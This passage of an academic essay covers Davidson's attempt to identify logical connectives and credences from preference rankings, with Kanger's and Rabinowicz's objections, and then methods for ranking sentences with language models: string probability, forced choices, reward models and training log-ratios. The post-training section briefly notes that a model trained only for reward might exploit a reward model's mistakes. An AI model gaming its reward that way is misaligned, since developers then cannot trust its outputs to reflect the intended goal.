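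Rabinowicz adds that even with a perfect test for independence, the interpreter could not tell "neither … nor" from "not both", because "s tol s" means not-s on both readings.

### Exclusive "or"

In an unpublished lecture in Oslo in autumn 1979, Davidson started from exclusive "or" ("s or t, but not both") instead. The choice connects with Ramsey, whose gamble "A if C happens, B if it doesn't" resembles "either C and A, or not-C and B". This would only have been a start, since exclusive "or" can't define all the other connectives. For an unknown connective "tol" to pass Davidson's test for exclusive "or", "s tol t" must rank no higher than s and no lower than t whenever the speaker prefers s to t.

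The philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal had arranged the meeting because he thought Stig Kanger's skill as a logician would help. There, Kanger showed Davidson that exclusive "or" itself can fail the test. Rabinowicz gives an example with three equally likely states worth 0, 2 and 3, which we can picture as the red, green and blue sectors of a spinner. "It lands on red or green" is worth 1, and "It lands on red or blue" is worth 1.5. Exactly one of these sentences is true if the spinner lands on green or blue, which is worth 2.5. The exclusive disjunction therefore ranks above both of its parts, because it excludes red, the worst outcome and the only one where both sentences are true.

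Kanger turned this into a paradox in a two-page note published in March 1980. He set out two conditions that he said "seem evident". The first is Davidson's condition that the exclusive disjunction of two sentences never ranks above both or below both. The second is that some pair of sentences and their two negations occupy four different levels. No transitive ranking satisfies both.

To prove this, suppose that s ranks above t, and let x be their exclusive disjunction. By the first condition, x lies between s and t or level with one of them. If x is strictly below s, the condition also applies to s and x. Their exclusive disjunction is t, so t can't rank below x and must be level with it. Either way, x is level with s or t. The same reasoning applies to not-s and not-t, whose exclusive disjunction is also x, since exactly one of two sentences is true when exactly one of their negations is.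 So x is level with one sentence from each pair. Those two sentences are therefore level with each other, and the four sentences occupy at most three levels.

In the spinner example, the two sentences are worth 1 and 1.5, and their negations are worth 3 and 2. If a speaker had these preferences, a word that did mean exclusive "or" would fail Davidson's test. The test would work for incompatible sentences, where it follows from the averaging condition, but the interpreter can't tell which sentences are incompatible before she knows any logical words.

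### Sixteen candidates for "not both"

A two-place truth-functional connective is defined by whether the compound is true or false in each of four cases: both parts true, only the first, only the second, or neither, so there are sixteen such connectives. If the interpreter puts the same sentence in both places, only the first and last cases can arise, so "s tol s" must be equivalent to not-s, a tautology, s itself or a contradiction. Four of the sixteen connectives produce each result.

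Davidson's published test has two parts. The first, the tautology rule, uses a sample sentence Z of the form "a tol (a tol a)". In his wording, if s ranks above Z, then Z ranks at least as high as "s tol s", and if s ranks below Z, then "s tol s" ranks at least as high as Z. The second, the difference requirement, is that "s tol s" and "t tol t" differ in desirability for some s and t. The table shows the results for the sixteen candidates.

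| "s tol s" comes to | "s tol t" means | Z comes to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| not s | not both s and t | a tautology | passes |
| not s | neither s nor t | a contradiction | passes both parts |
| not s | not s; not t | an ordinary sentence | fails the tautology rule |
| a tautology | if s then t; always true | a tautology | fails the difference requirement |
| a tautology | if t then s; s if and only if t | an ordinary sentence | fails both parts |
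| s | s and t; s or t; s; t | an ordinary sentence | fails the tautology rule |
| a contradiction | t but not s; always false | a contradiction | passes the tautology rule; the rest depends on the reading |
| a contradiction | s but not t; exactly one of s and t | an ordinary sentence | fails the tautology rule |

The test doesn't rule out "neither … nor". If "tol" has that meaning, Z is a contradiction. Contradictions have no place in the ranking, so nothing ranks above or below Z and the tautology rule never applies. The difference requirement doesn't rule it out either, because "s tol s" then means not-s, and negations differ in desirability.

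Rabinowicz says that the connective that always yields a falsehood also survives. He takes the difference requirement to say that "s tol s" and "t tol t" are not ranked equally for some s and t, which is true when neither has a place in the ranking. On this reading "t but not s" also survives, although he doesn't mention it. But Davidson's wording requires the two sentences to differ in desirability, so presumably each must have a desirability, and then both connectives fail. "Neither … nor" survives on either reading, so Davidson is wrong that "not both" is the only possible interpretation.

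Rabinowicz repairs the test by requiring that some sentence rank at least as high as some Z, which ensures that Z has a place in the ranking. This requirement removes every candidate for which Z is a contradiction, leaving only "not both".

The repair assumes that the speaker leaves contradictions out of the ranking. But someone might rank a contradiction level with a tautology, perhaps because neither tells him anything. If "tol" means "neither … nor", Z is then at 0, and s and not-s never rank on the same side of it, so "neither … nor" passes all three conditions. This could easily happen with a forced choice, which makes a language model pick one of two sentences even when one can't be true.

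### Words that are not truth-functional

Davidson assumes that "tol" is truth-functional, meaning that the truth of "s tol t" depends only on whether s and t are true. But a language also has phrases like "it is impossible that both" and "it is improbable that both". Rabinowicz objects that the interpreter might mistake one of these for "not both", since the test doesn't exclude them. Someone who would be pleased to hear that his operation will succeed would be sorry to hear either that it will fail or that success is improbable.

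The mistake would distort the credences. Suppose the operation's success is worth 3 to him and its failure −1. With the tautology at 0, the formula gives him a credence of 0.25 in success. Now suppose that on hearing "Success is improbable" he would lower this to 0.1. The sentence is then worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6. If the interpreter takes it to be the negation of "The operation succeeds", she calculates a credence of 0.6 / 3.6, or about 0.17, instead of 0.25, because she has used −0.6 as the value of failure when its value is −1.

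Rabinowicz points out that the interpreter could easily avoid this if she also knew which sentences the speaker holds true and which he holds false. If "tol" means "not both", he holds "s tol t" false exactly when he holds both s and t true. If it means "it is improbable that both", he can hold "s tol t" false without holding both true. For example, a man watching a fair coin will deny that heads is improbable without believing that the coin lands heads.

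Davidson had used holding a sentence true as evidence in his earlier work, and this attitude is as extensional as preferring a sentence true. Rabinowicz can only guess why he gave it up. Davidson may have liked the elegance of having one kind of data, or Jeffrey's work may have made him doubt that holding true fits well with degrees of belief. Someone who holds each of two sentences true should hold their conjunction true, but high credence doesn't carry over in this way. In a lottery with a thousand tickets, a person can be almost sure that any given ticket will lose and still be certain that one of them will win.

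### Assuming rationality to find the words for it

The second objection is to the tautology rule, which holds for people whose preferences follow expected desirability as Jeffrey describes it. To check that a speaker's preferences do, the interpreter has to see whether they satisfy conditions such as averaging. These conditions are about disjunctions and negations, so she has to identify the logical words first, but she identifies them by assuming that the conditions hold.

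Rabinowicz describes a speaker who ranks sentences another way. He judges each sentence by the case most like the actual world in which it is true, which is one way of understanding "other things being equal". The speaker's word for "not both" passes the test, including the added condition. For him, every true sentence, including a tautology, is worth as much as the actual world. If the interpreter puts these values into the formula for credence, she gets 1 for every truth he cares about and 0 for every falsehood. She finds the right word but concludes that he is certain of everything and never wrong.

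A reasonable person may also break the averaging condition, as in an example Rabinowicz adapts from the economist Maurice Allais. A cautious man prefers a million dollars for certain (A) to a 0.9 chance of five million (B). Suppose A and B are equally likely. Then "A or B" gives him one million with probability 0.5, five million with probability 0.45 and nothing with probability 0.05. He may prefer B to this, because if he has to risk getting nothing, he may as well take a slightly larger risk for the bigger prize. He then ranks "A or B" below both A and B, even though he understands "or".

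Rabinowicz thinks a reply in Davidson's spirit meets both objections. The interpreter should assume "tol" means "not both" and see whether the rest of the ranking makes sense. If it does, she has evidence both that she has the right word and that the speaker's preferences follow expected desirability. If it doesn't, she can try another word, and eventually another kind of preference data.

She can catch the error about "improbable" by applying the construction twice. If "s tol s" means not-s, then "(s tol s) tol (s tol s)" means not-not-s and must rank equally with s. "It is improbable that success is improbable" is not equivalent to "The operation succeeds", so there is no reason for those two to rank equally. She can also detect the speaker who judges by the nearest case, because he ranks sentences that he is supposedly certain are false, and Jeffrey's theory does not rank such sentences.

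The cautious man is a harder case because his preferences fit the theory nearly everywhere. The interpreter has to decide whether the few exceptions show that she has picked the wrong word or that he doesn't follow the averaging condition. The reply works best for speakers who are almost entirely coherent.

### Too few sentences

Once the interpreter has identified the connectives, she relies on the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem. By this theorem, any ranking that satisfies averaging, impartiality and some technical conditions can be produced by credences and desirabilities. Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that averaging and continuity alone admit rankings too general for decision theory, and that adding impartiality guarantees a probability and a desirability of the usual kind.

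The theorem applies to a Boolean algebra, a collection closed under "not", "and" and "or". Sentences form a Boolean algebra if logically equivalent ones count as the same item. The theorem also requires the algebra to be atomless and complete. It is atomless if any consistent sentence can be made stronger by adding detail and still be consistent. It is complete if every set of sentences, even an infinite one, has a strongest sentence that all of them imply, in effect their disjunction.

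No language can meet both requirements. A language with only finitely many non-equivalent sentences is complete, but some of its sentences are so detailed that no consistent sentence is stronger. A language with infinitely many is not complete. To be complete, it would need a disjunction for every set of sentences of the form "The first head comes on toss n". English has one for the even-numbered tosses and one for the prime-numbered tosses. But there are uncountably many such sets, which means no infinite list could include them all, and different sets need non-equivalent disjunctions. The sentences of a language can all be listed, because each is a finite string from a finite alphabet, so some sets have no disjunction.

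Rabinowicz gives a different proof, which he credits to Sten Lindström, but it has a gap. It uses an infinite list that settles every elementary sentence, such as "Toss 1 lands heads" and "Toss 2 lands heads". In a complete algebra, some sentence must be the weakest that implies everything on the list. Rabinowicz claims that this sentence would have to be consistent, which is impossible because any consistent sentence leaves some toss open. But a contradiction also implies everything on the list. Since no consistent sentence does, the contradiction is the weakest one. The algebra contains it, so the list doesn't show that the algebra is incomplete. The counting argument still proves the theorem.

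Rabinowicz concludes that Davidson's project is "doomed from the start" because Davidson had to replace Jeffrey's propositions with sentences, and the theorem doesn't apply to sentences. That conclusion seems too strong. The theorem's requirements are sufficient for finding credences and desirabilities but not necessary, and the interpreter can make a lot of progress with fewer sentences than the theorem requires.

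To compare the graduate's credences in Leeds and Hull, for example, the interpreter needed only sentences that divide "The letter offers Hull" into equally likely parts. If the graduate doesn't care how a coin lands, ten tosses give 1,024 such parts, which is enough to place the ratio of the two credences between 0.333 and 0.334. A countable language can describe any number of tosses, so it has enough sentences for any degree of precision.

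Much smaller languages, however, don't have enough sentences. If a speaker has only s, not-s and a tautology, and ranks s above the tautology and the tautology above not-s, his ranking fits every credence in s between 0 and 1. Rabinowicz, following Jeffrey, says the theorem needs atomlessness and completeness only to prove that credences and desirabilities exist, not to limit how far they can vary. That can't be right for a language this small.

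In a countable language, suitable numbers are not guaranteed to exist. Suppose a devout man wants more money but would not accept the slightest reduction in his chance of salvation for any sum. His preferences satisfy averaging and impartiality, but no single scale of desirability fits them if his language is rich enough to describe ever smaller changes in that chance. An extra condition that excludes such preferences might be enough for a countable version of the theorem. Rabinowicz grants that an approximate version would rescue Davidson's project, but warns that proving one is "certainly not a trivial exercise", and is surprised that Davidson never took up the question.

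*Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities* (1978) addresses part of the problem by studying conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for Jeffrey's numbers to exist. The finite theory of Davidson and Suppes does not help here because it relies on gambles.

Joyce (1999) gives a more general reply in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*. He treats Bolker's structural conditions as requirements that a ranking be extendible, so the agent doesn't need preferences over endlessly divisible propositions as long as the preferences she has could be part of a coherent ranking that covers them. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, takes the same approach to degrees of belief, for which one standard theorem also requires that every possibility divide further.

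This helps Davidson show that credences and desirabilities exist. If a speaker's ranking of sentences is part of a larger ranking that satisfies the theorem, then both exist for the larger ranking, and so for his sentences. But the interpreter gets no more evidence. She sees only the speaker's actual preferences, and there may be many ways to extend them that give his sentences different credences. She also has to know that an extension is possible, and she can't find that out by asking him about propositions he has no words for.

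The interpreter could teach the speaker new words, or get him to consider distinctions he hadn't thought of. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models something like this within Jeffrey's framework, with an operation that refines an agent's representation of a decision. The interpreter would then have to find out whether the refinement had changed the speaker's earlier preferences.

### When the interpreter already reads the language

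A researcher who studies a language model's rankings doesn't have to look for "tol", because she can write "not", "and" and "or" in the English sentences she gives the model. This avoids the three failed tests, but it removes the part of the method that was Davidson's own. In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, he says that his data are of the same sort as in any experimental test of decision theory, except that the experimenter doesn't assume she knows what the sentences mean. If the researcher does assume she knows, she is applying Jeffrey's theory to a new subject, and success would not show that preferences can reveal meanings.

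There are still too few sentences, because a model accepts only a limited length of text and so can compare only finitely many. In practice the researcher will run out of time first. Three elementary sentences give 255 consistent combinations that are not logically equivalent, and 32,385 pairs to compare. Four give 65,535 combinations and over two billion pairs. If she assumed the model's preferences were transitive, she could sort the sentences with about a million comparisons instead of comparing every pair. Five elementary sentences give more than four billion combinations, so she will have to choose a small sample, and her choice will determine how precisely she can calculate any credence.

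She also assumes that the model's preferences treat the connectives as Jeffrey's theory does. A model may handle "or" well when it writes an essay or solves a logic puzzle and still treat it differently when it compares outcomes. Part of the difficulty is that in ordinary English, "You get Monday or Tuesday off" usually suggests that you may pick the day, which makes it worth at least as much as the better of the two. Jeffrey's theory puts it between them, because it assumes the sentence leaves open which day you get. A model that read the sentence as most people do and ranked it above both days would look incoherent. "Not" can cause similar trouble, since "The bridge did not collapse" suggests that there was some danger it would.

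The researcher knows which phrase should mean "not both", so she can use Davidson's test as a check. She can see whether a sentence and its negation ever fall on the same side of a tautology in the model's ranking, whether "It is not the case that the museum will not open" ranks level with "The museum will open", and whether "s or t" ranks level with "t or s". If the ranking passes, she has some reason to think that the model uses these words as the theory requires when it compares sentences. If it fails, she faces the same uncertainty as the interpreter of the cautious man. The model may understand the words differently, its preferences may be incoherent, or her prompts may not have elicited preferences at all.

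## What sentence rankings do language models supply?

A researcher applying Davidson's method to a language model can rank sentences in at least four ways. She can compute how probable the model makes each sentence as a piece of text, ask the model to choose between two described outcomes, score sentences with a separate network that predicts what human raters like, or measure how much training has raised or lowered each sentence's probability. Most of these methods rely on the probabilities the model computes for the next token each time it adds to a text.

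### Next-token probabilities

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Google's Gemma models have about 256,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If u(i) is the score of token i, then

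P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The number τ is the temperature, which the user can often set. Suppose there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5 the first would rise to 0.87, and as the temperature approaches 0 the token with the highest score wins every time. The program draws a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one.

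### String probability

The probability of a whole sentence follows by the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given the ones before it:

P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ given t₁) × … × P(tₙ given t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a text, "train" 0.002 after "The", "is" 0.1 after "The train", and "late" 0.02 after "The train is". The string probability of "The train is late" is then 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.1 × 0.02, or two in ten million. A researcher can feed in the sentence and read off the four probabilities without waiting for the model to write it. She needs no prompt, though any text she puts in front will change the result. After "The departure board had been red all morning", the sentence would be far more probable.

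Ranking sentences by string probability puts long ones at a disadvantage, because each added token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If "The train is late" has a probability of 200 in a billion, and "again" has a probability of 0.03 after it, then "The train is late again" has a probability of 6 in a billion. A sentence can never be more probable than its opening words. This is awkward for Davidson's method, which compares sentences with longer ones built from them.

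Linguists who use string probability to predict which sentences people find acceptable correct for length in several ways, and *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) compares two of these corrections with the uncorrected figure. The first divides the log probability by the number of tokens. The two train sentences have log probabilities of −15.4 and −18.9, so their averages are −3.86 and −3.79, and the longer sentence ranks first. The second divides by a gentler function of length, ((5 + n)/6)^α, where n is the number of tokens and the researcher sets α. With α at 1, the results are −10.3 and −11.4, and the shorter sentence ranks first again. A further formula, in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), also removes the effect of rare words by subtracting the log probability the sentence would have if each word counted only for its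 overall frequency. Linguists designed these corrections to match human judgements of acceptability, so they give no reason to prefer one ordering to another when the question is what a model would rather have true.

String probability also depends on both what a sentence says and how it says it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, note that a good model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", since people write about a "he" far more often than about a Cordelia. Subject matter can even outweigh grammar, as when GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. To avoid this problem, Hu and colleagues compare sentences that differ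 in one small error and otherwise convey the same message. Davidson's researcher can't do this, because she needs to compare sentences that convey different messages.

### Choosing between two outcomes

A researcher can also ask a model directly which of two outcomes it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They labelled two of them Option A and Option B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and forced a choice by telling the model to reply only with "A" or "B". Since a model's answers to the same question can vary, they asked repeatedly, swapped the order of the options, and counted the answers. If a model picks the parrot in 15 answers out of 20, its estimated probability of choosing the parrot is 0.75.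 Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they used a procedure that selects the pairs likely to be most informative.

With some models, researchers don't need to count repeated answers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, described two investment portfolios to a model, each with an expected return and a measure of risk. They ended the prompt with "I choose Option" so that the next token would be the answer. For seven models whose internal workings are open to inspection, they read the scores of "A" and "B" directly from a single run. For five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly had to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers.

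The scores and the counts are closely related. If we divide the softmax formula for "A" by the formula for "B", the sum over the vocabulary cancels:

P(A) / P(B) = exp([u(A) − u(B)] / τ).

At a temperature of 1, a gap of 1.1 between the scores gives odds of about three to one, so "A" makes up about 75 per cent of the valid answers. This share doesn't depend on how much probability the model gives to other tokens.

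Economists have a standard model of people who choose inconsistently. A person has a fixed utility for each option, but every time she chooses, a random error is added to each one, and she takes the option with the higher total. Let the errors be τe(A) and τe(B), where e(A) and e(B) are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided relative of the bell curve. The difference between two such draws follows a simple S-shaped curve, so the probability that she chooses A is

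P(e(B) − e(A) < [u(A) − u(B)]/τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)]/τ)).

With a gap of 1.1 and τ = 1, this is again 0.75. Softmax gives the same result when we count only the answers "A" and "B". An observer couldn't distinguish the model from a person by the answers alone if the person's utilities were u(A) and u(B) and their judgement wavered by an amount that depends on τ. Buchanan and Foster prove this for the whole vocabulary. Mazeika and colleagues use a similar model with normally distributed errors, which can be larger for some outcomes than others.

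The equivalence holds for any tokens. For example, the scores of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" fit the formula, but nobody would conclude from this that the model wants the keys to be plural. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat it as an open question whether the scores behave like preferences, and test whether they stay the same when the researcher changes something that shouldn't matter.

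The order of the options is one such thing, because many models favour a label regardless of what it stands for. When Buchanan and Foster offered Google's Gemma 4 two identical portfolios, it put nearly all its probability on one of the labels. They correct for this by asking every question twice, with the options swapped. Suppose the score of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 1.9 when the parrot is Option A, and falls short by 0.3 when the parrot is Option B. The parrot's advantage is half the difference between these two results, (1.9 + 0.3)/2 = 1.1, and the remaining 0.8 is the advantage of the label "A".

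Counting answers in both orders and averaging them is a weaker correction. If the parrot's advantage stays at 1.1 but the label's advantage is 8, the model will answer "A" almost every time, whichever option that is, and on average it will choose the parrot in 50.04 per cent of cases. A researcher with access to the scores can still find the gap of 1.1, but one who can only count answers would need many thousands of them to tell this preference from indifference.

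One of Davidson's experiments at Stanford dealt with this kind of measurement. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, which appeared in a book on measurement the following year, started from the fact that people offered the same options twice don't always choose the same one. Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak didn't dismiss this as error. They took as basic the probability P(a, b) that someone who has to choose between a and b will choose a. Numbers u count as utilities, on their definition, if

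P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

A language model's score gaps satisfy this at a fixed temperature, as long as each outcome's score doesn't depend on which outcome the researcher pairs it with.

The definition breaks down when a choice is certain. Someone who always takes six cents over five, and always takes $5,000 over nothing, makes both choices with probability 1. The extra cent would then have to be worth as much as the $5,000, which Davidson and Marschak called "intuitively absurd". They could only assume that such cases didn't arise, and they designed their experiment to avoid them. A researcher who counts a model's answers has the same difficulty, because score gaps of 10 and 30 will both almost certainly produce 100 identical answers in 100 trials. She can tell the gaps apart by reading the scores instead.

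Davidson and Marschak had 17 Stanford students each make 319 choices by saying "A" or "B" to cards showing two small wagers. In a pilot study, people had nearly always repeated their earlier choice when they saw the same pair again, apparently because they remembered it. So Davidson and Marschak never showed anyone the same pair twice, and therefore couldn't estimate the probability of any single choice from its frequency. Instead, they looked for circular choices among sets of three wagers. Someone choosing at random would have averaged 19 circular sets out of 76, and the students averaged 10.4. A language model keeps no memory of earlier questions if the researcher starts a new session for each one, as Buchanan and Foster did. The researcher can then ask the same question a thousand times and estimate the probability of each answer from its frequency.

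### Scores that predict human raters

When developers turn a base model into an assistant, they usually can't afford to have people judge every response it produces during training. They have raters compare a limited number of responses in pairs, and train a reward model to predict the results. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r. During training, its developers adjust it so that, for two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers the first is as close as possible to

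1 / (1 + exp(−[r(first) − r(second)])).

This is called the Bradley–Terry model. It uses the same formula as a forced choice at a temperature of 1, but applies it to the raters' choices. If the two responses score 2 and 0.5, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability 0.82.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten publicly available reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. One small model built on Google's Gemma 2 gave "LOVE" 4.562, "felicity" 4.469 and "miracle" 3.859. If we read these as Bradley–Terry scores, the model predicts that raters will prefer "LOVE" to "felicity" 52 per cent of the time and to "miracle" 67 per cent of the time. The researchers also ranked the tokens by the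 probabilities that ordinary post-trained models gave them as answers, which put common words such as "The" and "A" near the top.

A reward model ranks responses to a particular prompt, so a sentence such as "I have won the lottery" has no score without one. Christian and colleagues found that rankings were sensitive to the wording of the prompt and differed considerably between reward models trained for similar purposes. The choice of base model may partly explain the differences between reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different base models had systematically different values even when they were trained on the same data. A reward model predicts raters' preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing its scores with the values of the language model trained with them.

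### Before and after training

The last ranking comes from comparing a post-trained model with its base model. This comparison is informative because of what post-training is meant to do.

If developers trained a model only to get high scores, it might learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For a given prompt, let base(y) and trained(y) be the probabilities that the two models give to a response y. Training then tries to maximise

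Σ trained(y) × [r(y) − β × log(trained(y)/base(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The average of the logarithm is called the KL divergence, and measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model. The number β is the rate at which developers trade reward against it. If β is large, the model must gain a lot of reward to justify a small move.

The best possible trained model can be worked out exactly. Define

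best(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ base(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(best(y)/base(y)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the quantity that training maximises, the base probabilities cancel, and what remains is

β log Z − β × Σ trained(y) × log(trained(y)/best(y)).

The first term is the same whatever the trained model does. The sum in the second is the divergence of the trained model from best(y), which is never negative and is 0 only when the two are identical. So training has fully succeeded when trained(y) equals best(y), and then

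β × log(trained(y)/base(y)) = r(y) − β log Z.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) contains the same derivation. The left-hand side can be computed from just the two models' string probabilities and β, and it equals the reward minus a constant that depends on the prompt but not on the response.

Suppose a model can reply to a customer only curtly or courteously, and β is 2. Then Z is 2.215, and the constant is 2 × log 2.215 = 1.59.

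| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Trained probability | β × log(trained/base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0.8 | 1 | 0.595 | −0.59 |
| Courteous | 0.2 | 3 | 0.405 | 1.41 |

The last column is the reward minus 1.59 in both rows. The trained model is still more likely to be curt, because the base model was curt so often. A ranking by string probability would therefore put the curt reply first, while a ranking by log-ratio puts the courteous one first. Response length also affects the log-ratio less, because each added token lowers both models' string probabilities but can raise or lower their ratio.

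The constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, but not when we compare responses to different prompts. If every possible reply to some other prompt earned a reward of 3, training would change nothing, and each reply would have a log-ratio of 0. The courteous reply above also earns 3, but its log-ratio is 1.41. A researcher who ranked responses to different prompts by log-ratio would be comparing numbers with different zero points.

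Real models fit the derivation only roughly. Training stops before it reaches the optimum. It also usually starts from a model that developers have already trained on examples of good responses, so a comparison with the original base model includes the effects of that earlier training. Developers may also reset the starting point during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, training against k successive starting points is equivalent to training once with β/k, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β). A researcher who didn't know about the resets would still recover the order of the rewards, but not their scale.

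Some developers train the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model, by replacing r in the Bradley–Terry formula with β × log(trained/base). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this term an implicit reward. But any two models have a log-ratio, and there is always some reward for which one of them would be the ideal result of training the other. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* calculates such rewards from the differences between Llama and Gemma base models, which separate companies built. A researcher therefore has to know something about how a model was trained to treat a log-ratio as the reward it was trained on.

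### Which rankings depend on a question

A language model assigns a string probability to every sentence, so any two models have a log-ratio for every sentence. A researcher can calculate it without questioning either model, but she needs access to the probabilities, which companies often withhold. The log-ratio for a sentence standing alone may not reflect any reward, because developers reward responses to prompts. A reward model needs a prompt for the sentence to respond to, but it scores each response separately, so nobody has to ask it to compare them.

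A forced choice, by contrast, can't be measured until someone has written a question. This is also true when we read the scores of "A" and "B" instead of counting answers, because the difference between the scores is the model's response to the question.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether a model's answers to questions about sentences reveal the probabilities it assigns to them. They compared the string probabilities of pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", then asked the models which was the better English sentence. Across six models, the answers often didn't match the string probabilities, and they matched less well as the question became less like a direct measurement. These models were small or early by today's standards, but the two procedures are still different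 measurements, so a researcher can't assume that one can replace the other.

With a forced choice, the researcher also has to assume that the model understands the question as she does. If she asked the model which outcome was "more likely" instead of which it would "prefer", the answers would have the same form and she could analyse them with the same formula. Her only reason for taking one ranking to be about desirability and the other about credence would be her own understanding of the English words.

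## Does the ranking show what the model prefers true or what it is likely to say?

A researcher can tell whether a ranking reflects desirability, credence or string probability without having to rely on the wording of her question. The three follow different laws, so she can check where logically related sentences fall in the ranking.

### Four reasons for a high place

Davidson's method needs a ranking of sentences by how much the model prefers them to be true. But a sentence might also rank high because the model is likely to produce it or gives it a high credence, or because it would make a good reply.

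Suppose an assistant model has just read a report that an earthquake has destroyed a town's hospital, and a user asks what happened last night. "The earthquake destroyed the hospital" is more likely to be written than "The earthquake did not destroy the hospital". It is also more probably true, and a better reply because it answers the question accurately. But if the model wants what most people want, it would much rather the hospital had not been destroyed, so the first sentence ranks lower by which sentence the model would prefer to be true, the standard that matters to Davidson.

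Other sentences show how the first three standards differ. "The moon is made of green cheese" is familiar text that nobody believes. "It depends on your circumstances" is a decent reply to many questions, but hardly anyone cares whether it is true.

As we saw with the meteor, the desirability of a sentence moves towards 0 as the agent becomes sure of it, and this complicates the hospital example. Suppose the model values the hospital's survival at 100 units more than its destruction. Before the report, with a credence of 0.01 that the hospital has gone, "The earthquake destroyed the hospital" has a desirability of −99 and its negation 1. After the report, with a credence of 0.98, the figures are −2 and 98. Both sentences have become more desirable, even though the news is bad. Their credences couldn't both rise, because the credence of a sentence must fall when that of its negation rises.

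The researcher can therefore tell the two apart by showing the model some news and seeing how a sentence and its negation move in the ranking relative to sentences that the news doesn't affect. Good news is a better test than bad news. If the model learns that the hospital has reopened, the desirabilities of "The hospital is open" and its negation both fall, for the same reason that the desirability of "The coffee is ready" did. Their string probabilities will probably both rise, because the news has brought up the subject. Bad news would raise both desirabilities and probably both string probabilities, so it wouldn't distinguish desirability from string probability.

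### What people choose to write

Hu and colleagues give a useful account of what string probability measures. They imagine a writer who picks a message m and then puts it into words, either correctly or with an error. If g records whether the writer follows the rules of grammar, the probability of a string is

P(string) = Σ P(string given m and g) × P(g given m) × P(m),

where the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. They assume that each message has one correct wording and that errors are rare. The probability of a grammatical sentence is then close to P(m). This is the probability that somebody will express the message, which is different from the probability that the message is true.

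Hu and colleagues tested the account on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese, each made up of a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The string probabilities within pairs were strongly correlated, as they should be if both depend mainly on a shared message. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. But when the researchers mixed English sentences together and tried to sort the grammatical from the ungrammatical by score alone, the results were poor, because differences between messages outweighed differences in grammar. Neither string probability nor any of four adjusted versions did better than 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

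How likely someone is to express a message depends on what people find worth expressing. Writers leave out what their readers already know, which researchers call reporting bias. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) give the standard example that "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe". "Green banana" is also more common than "yellow banana", because a writer has more reason to mention a banana's colour when it isn't yellow.

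Kamath and colleagues explain the habit with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include giving as much information as the occasion requires and no more. Someone captioning a photograph of a dog and a cat doesn't add that there are no parrots. In LAION, a large collection of image captions from the web, they found words that can express negation in 0.8 per cent of captions. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that only 0.1 per cent used negation to describe the picture. Negation would be just as rare in a collection ten times larger, since people would write the captions with the same habits. In their tests, adding data or parameters alone didn't teach models that match pictures with words to handle negation, counting or spatial relations.

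Those models work with images, so the results are only indirect evidence about models of text. Kamath and colleagues also say that developers of text models overcame the problem with breathing by adding large collections of common-sense statements. A current model will answer that more people breathe than murder, but it need not give "people breathe" the higher string probability. If writers mention murder more often than breathing, a model that predicts text well should too. A researcher would then be mistaken to read the ranking as one of credences.

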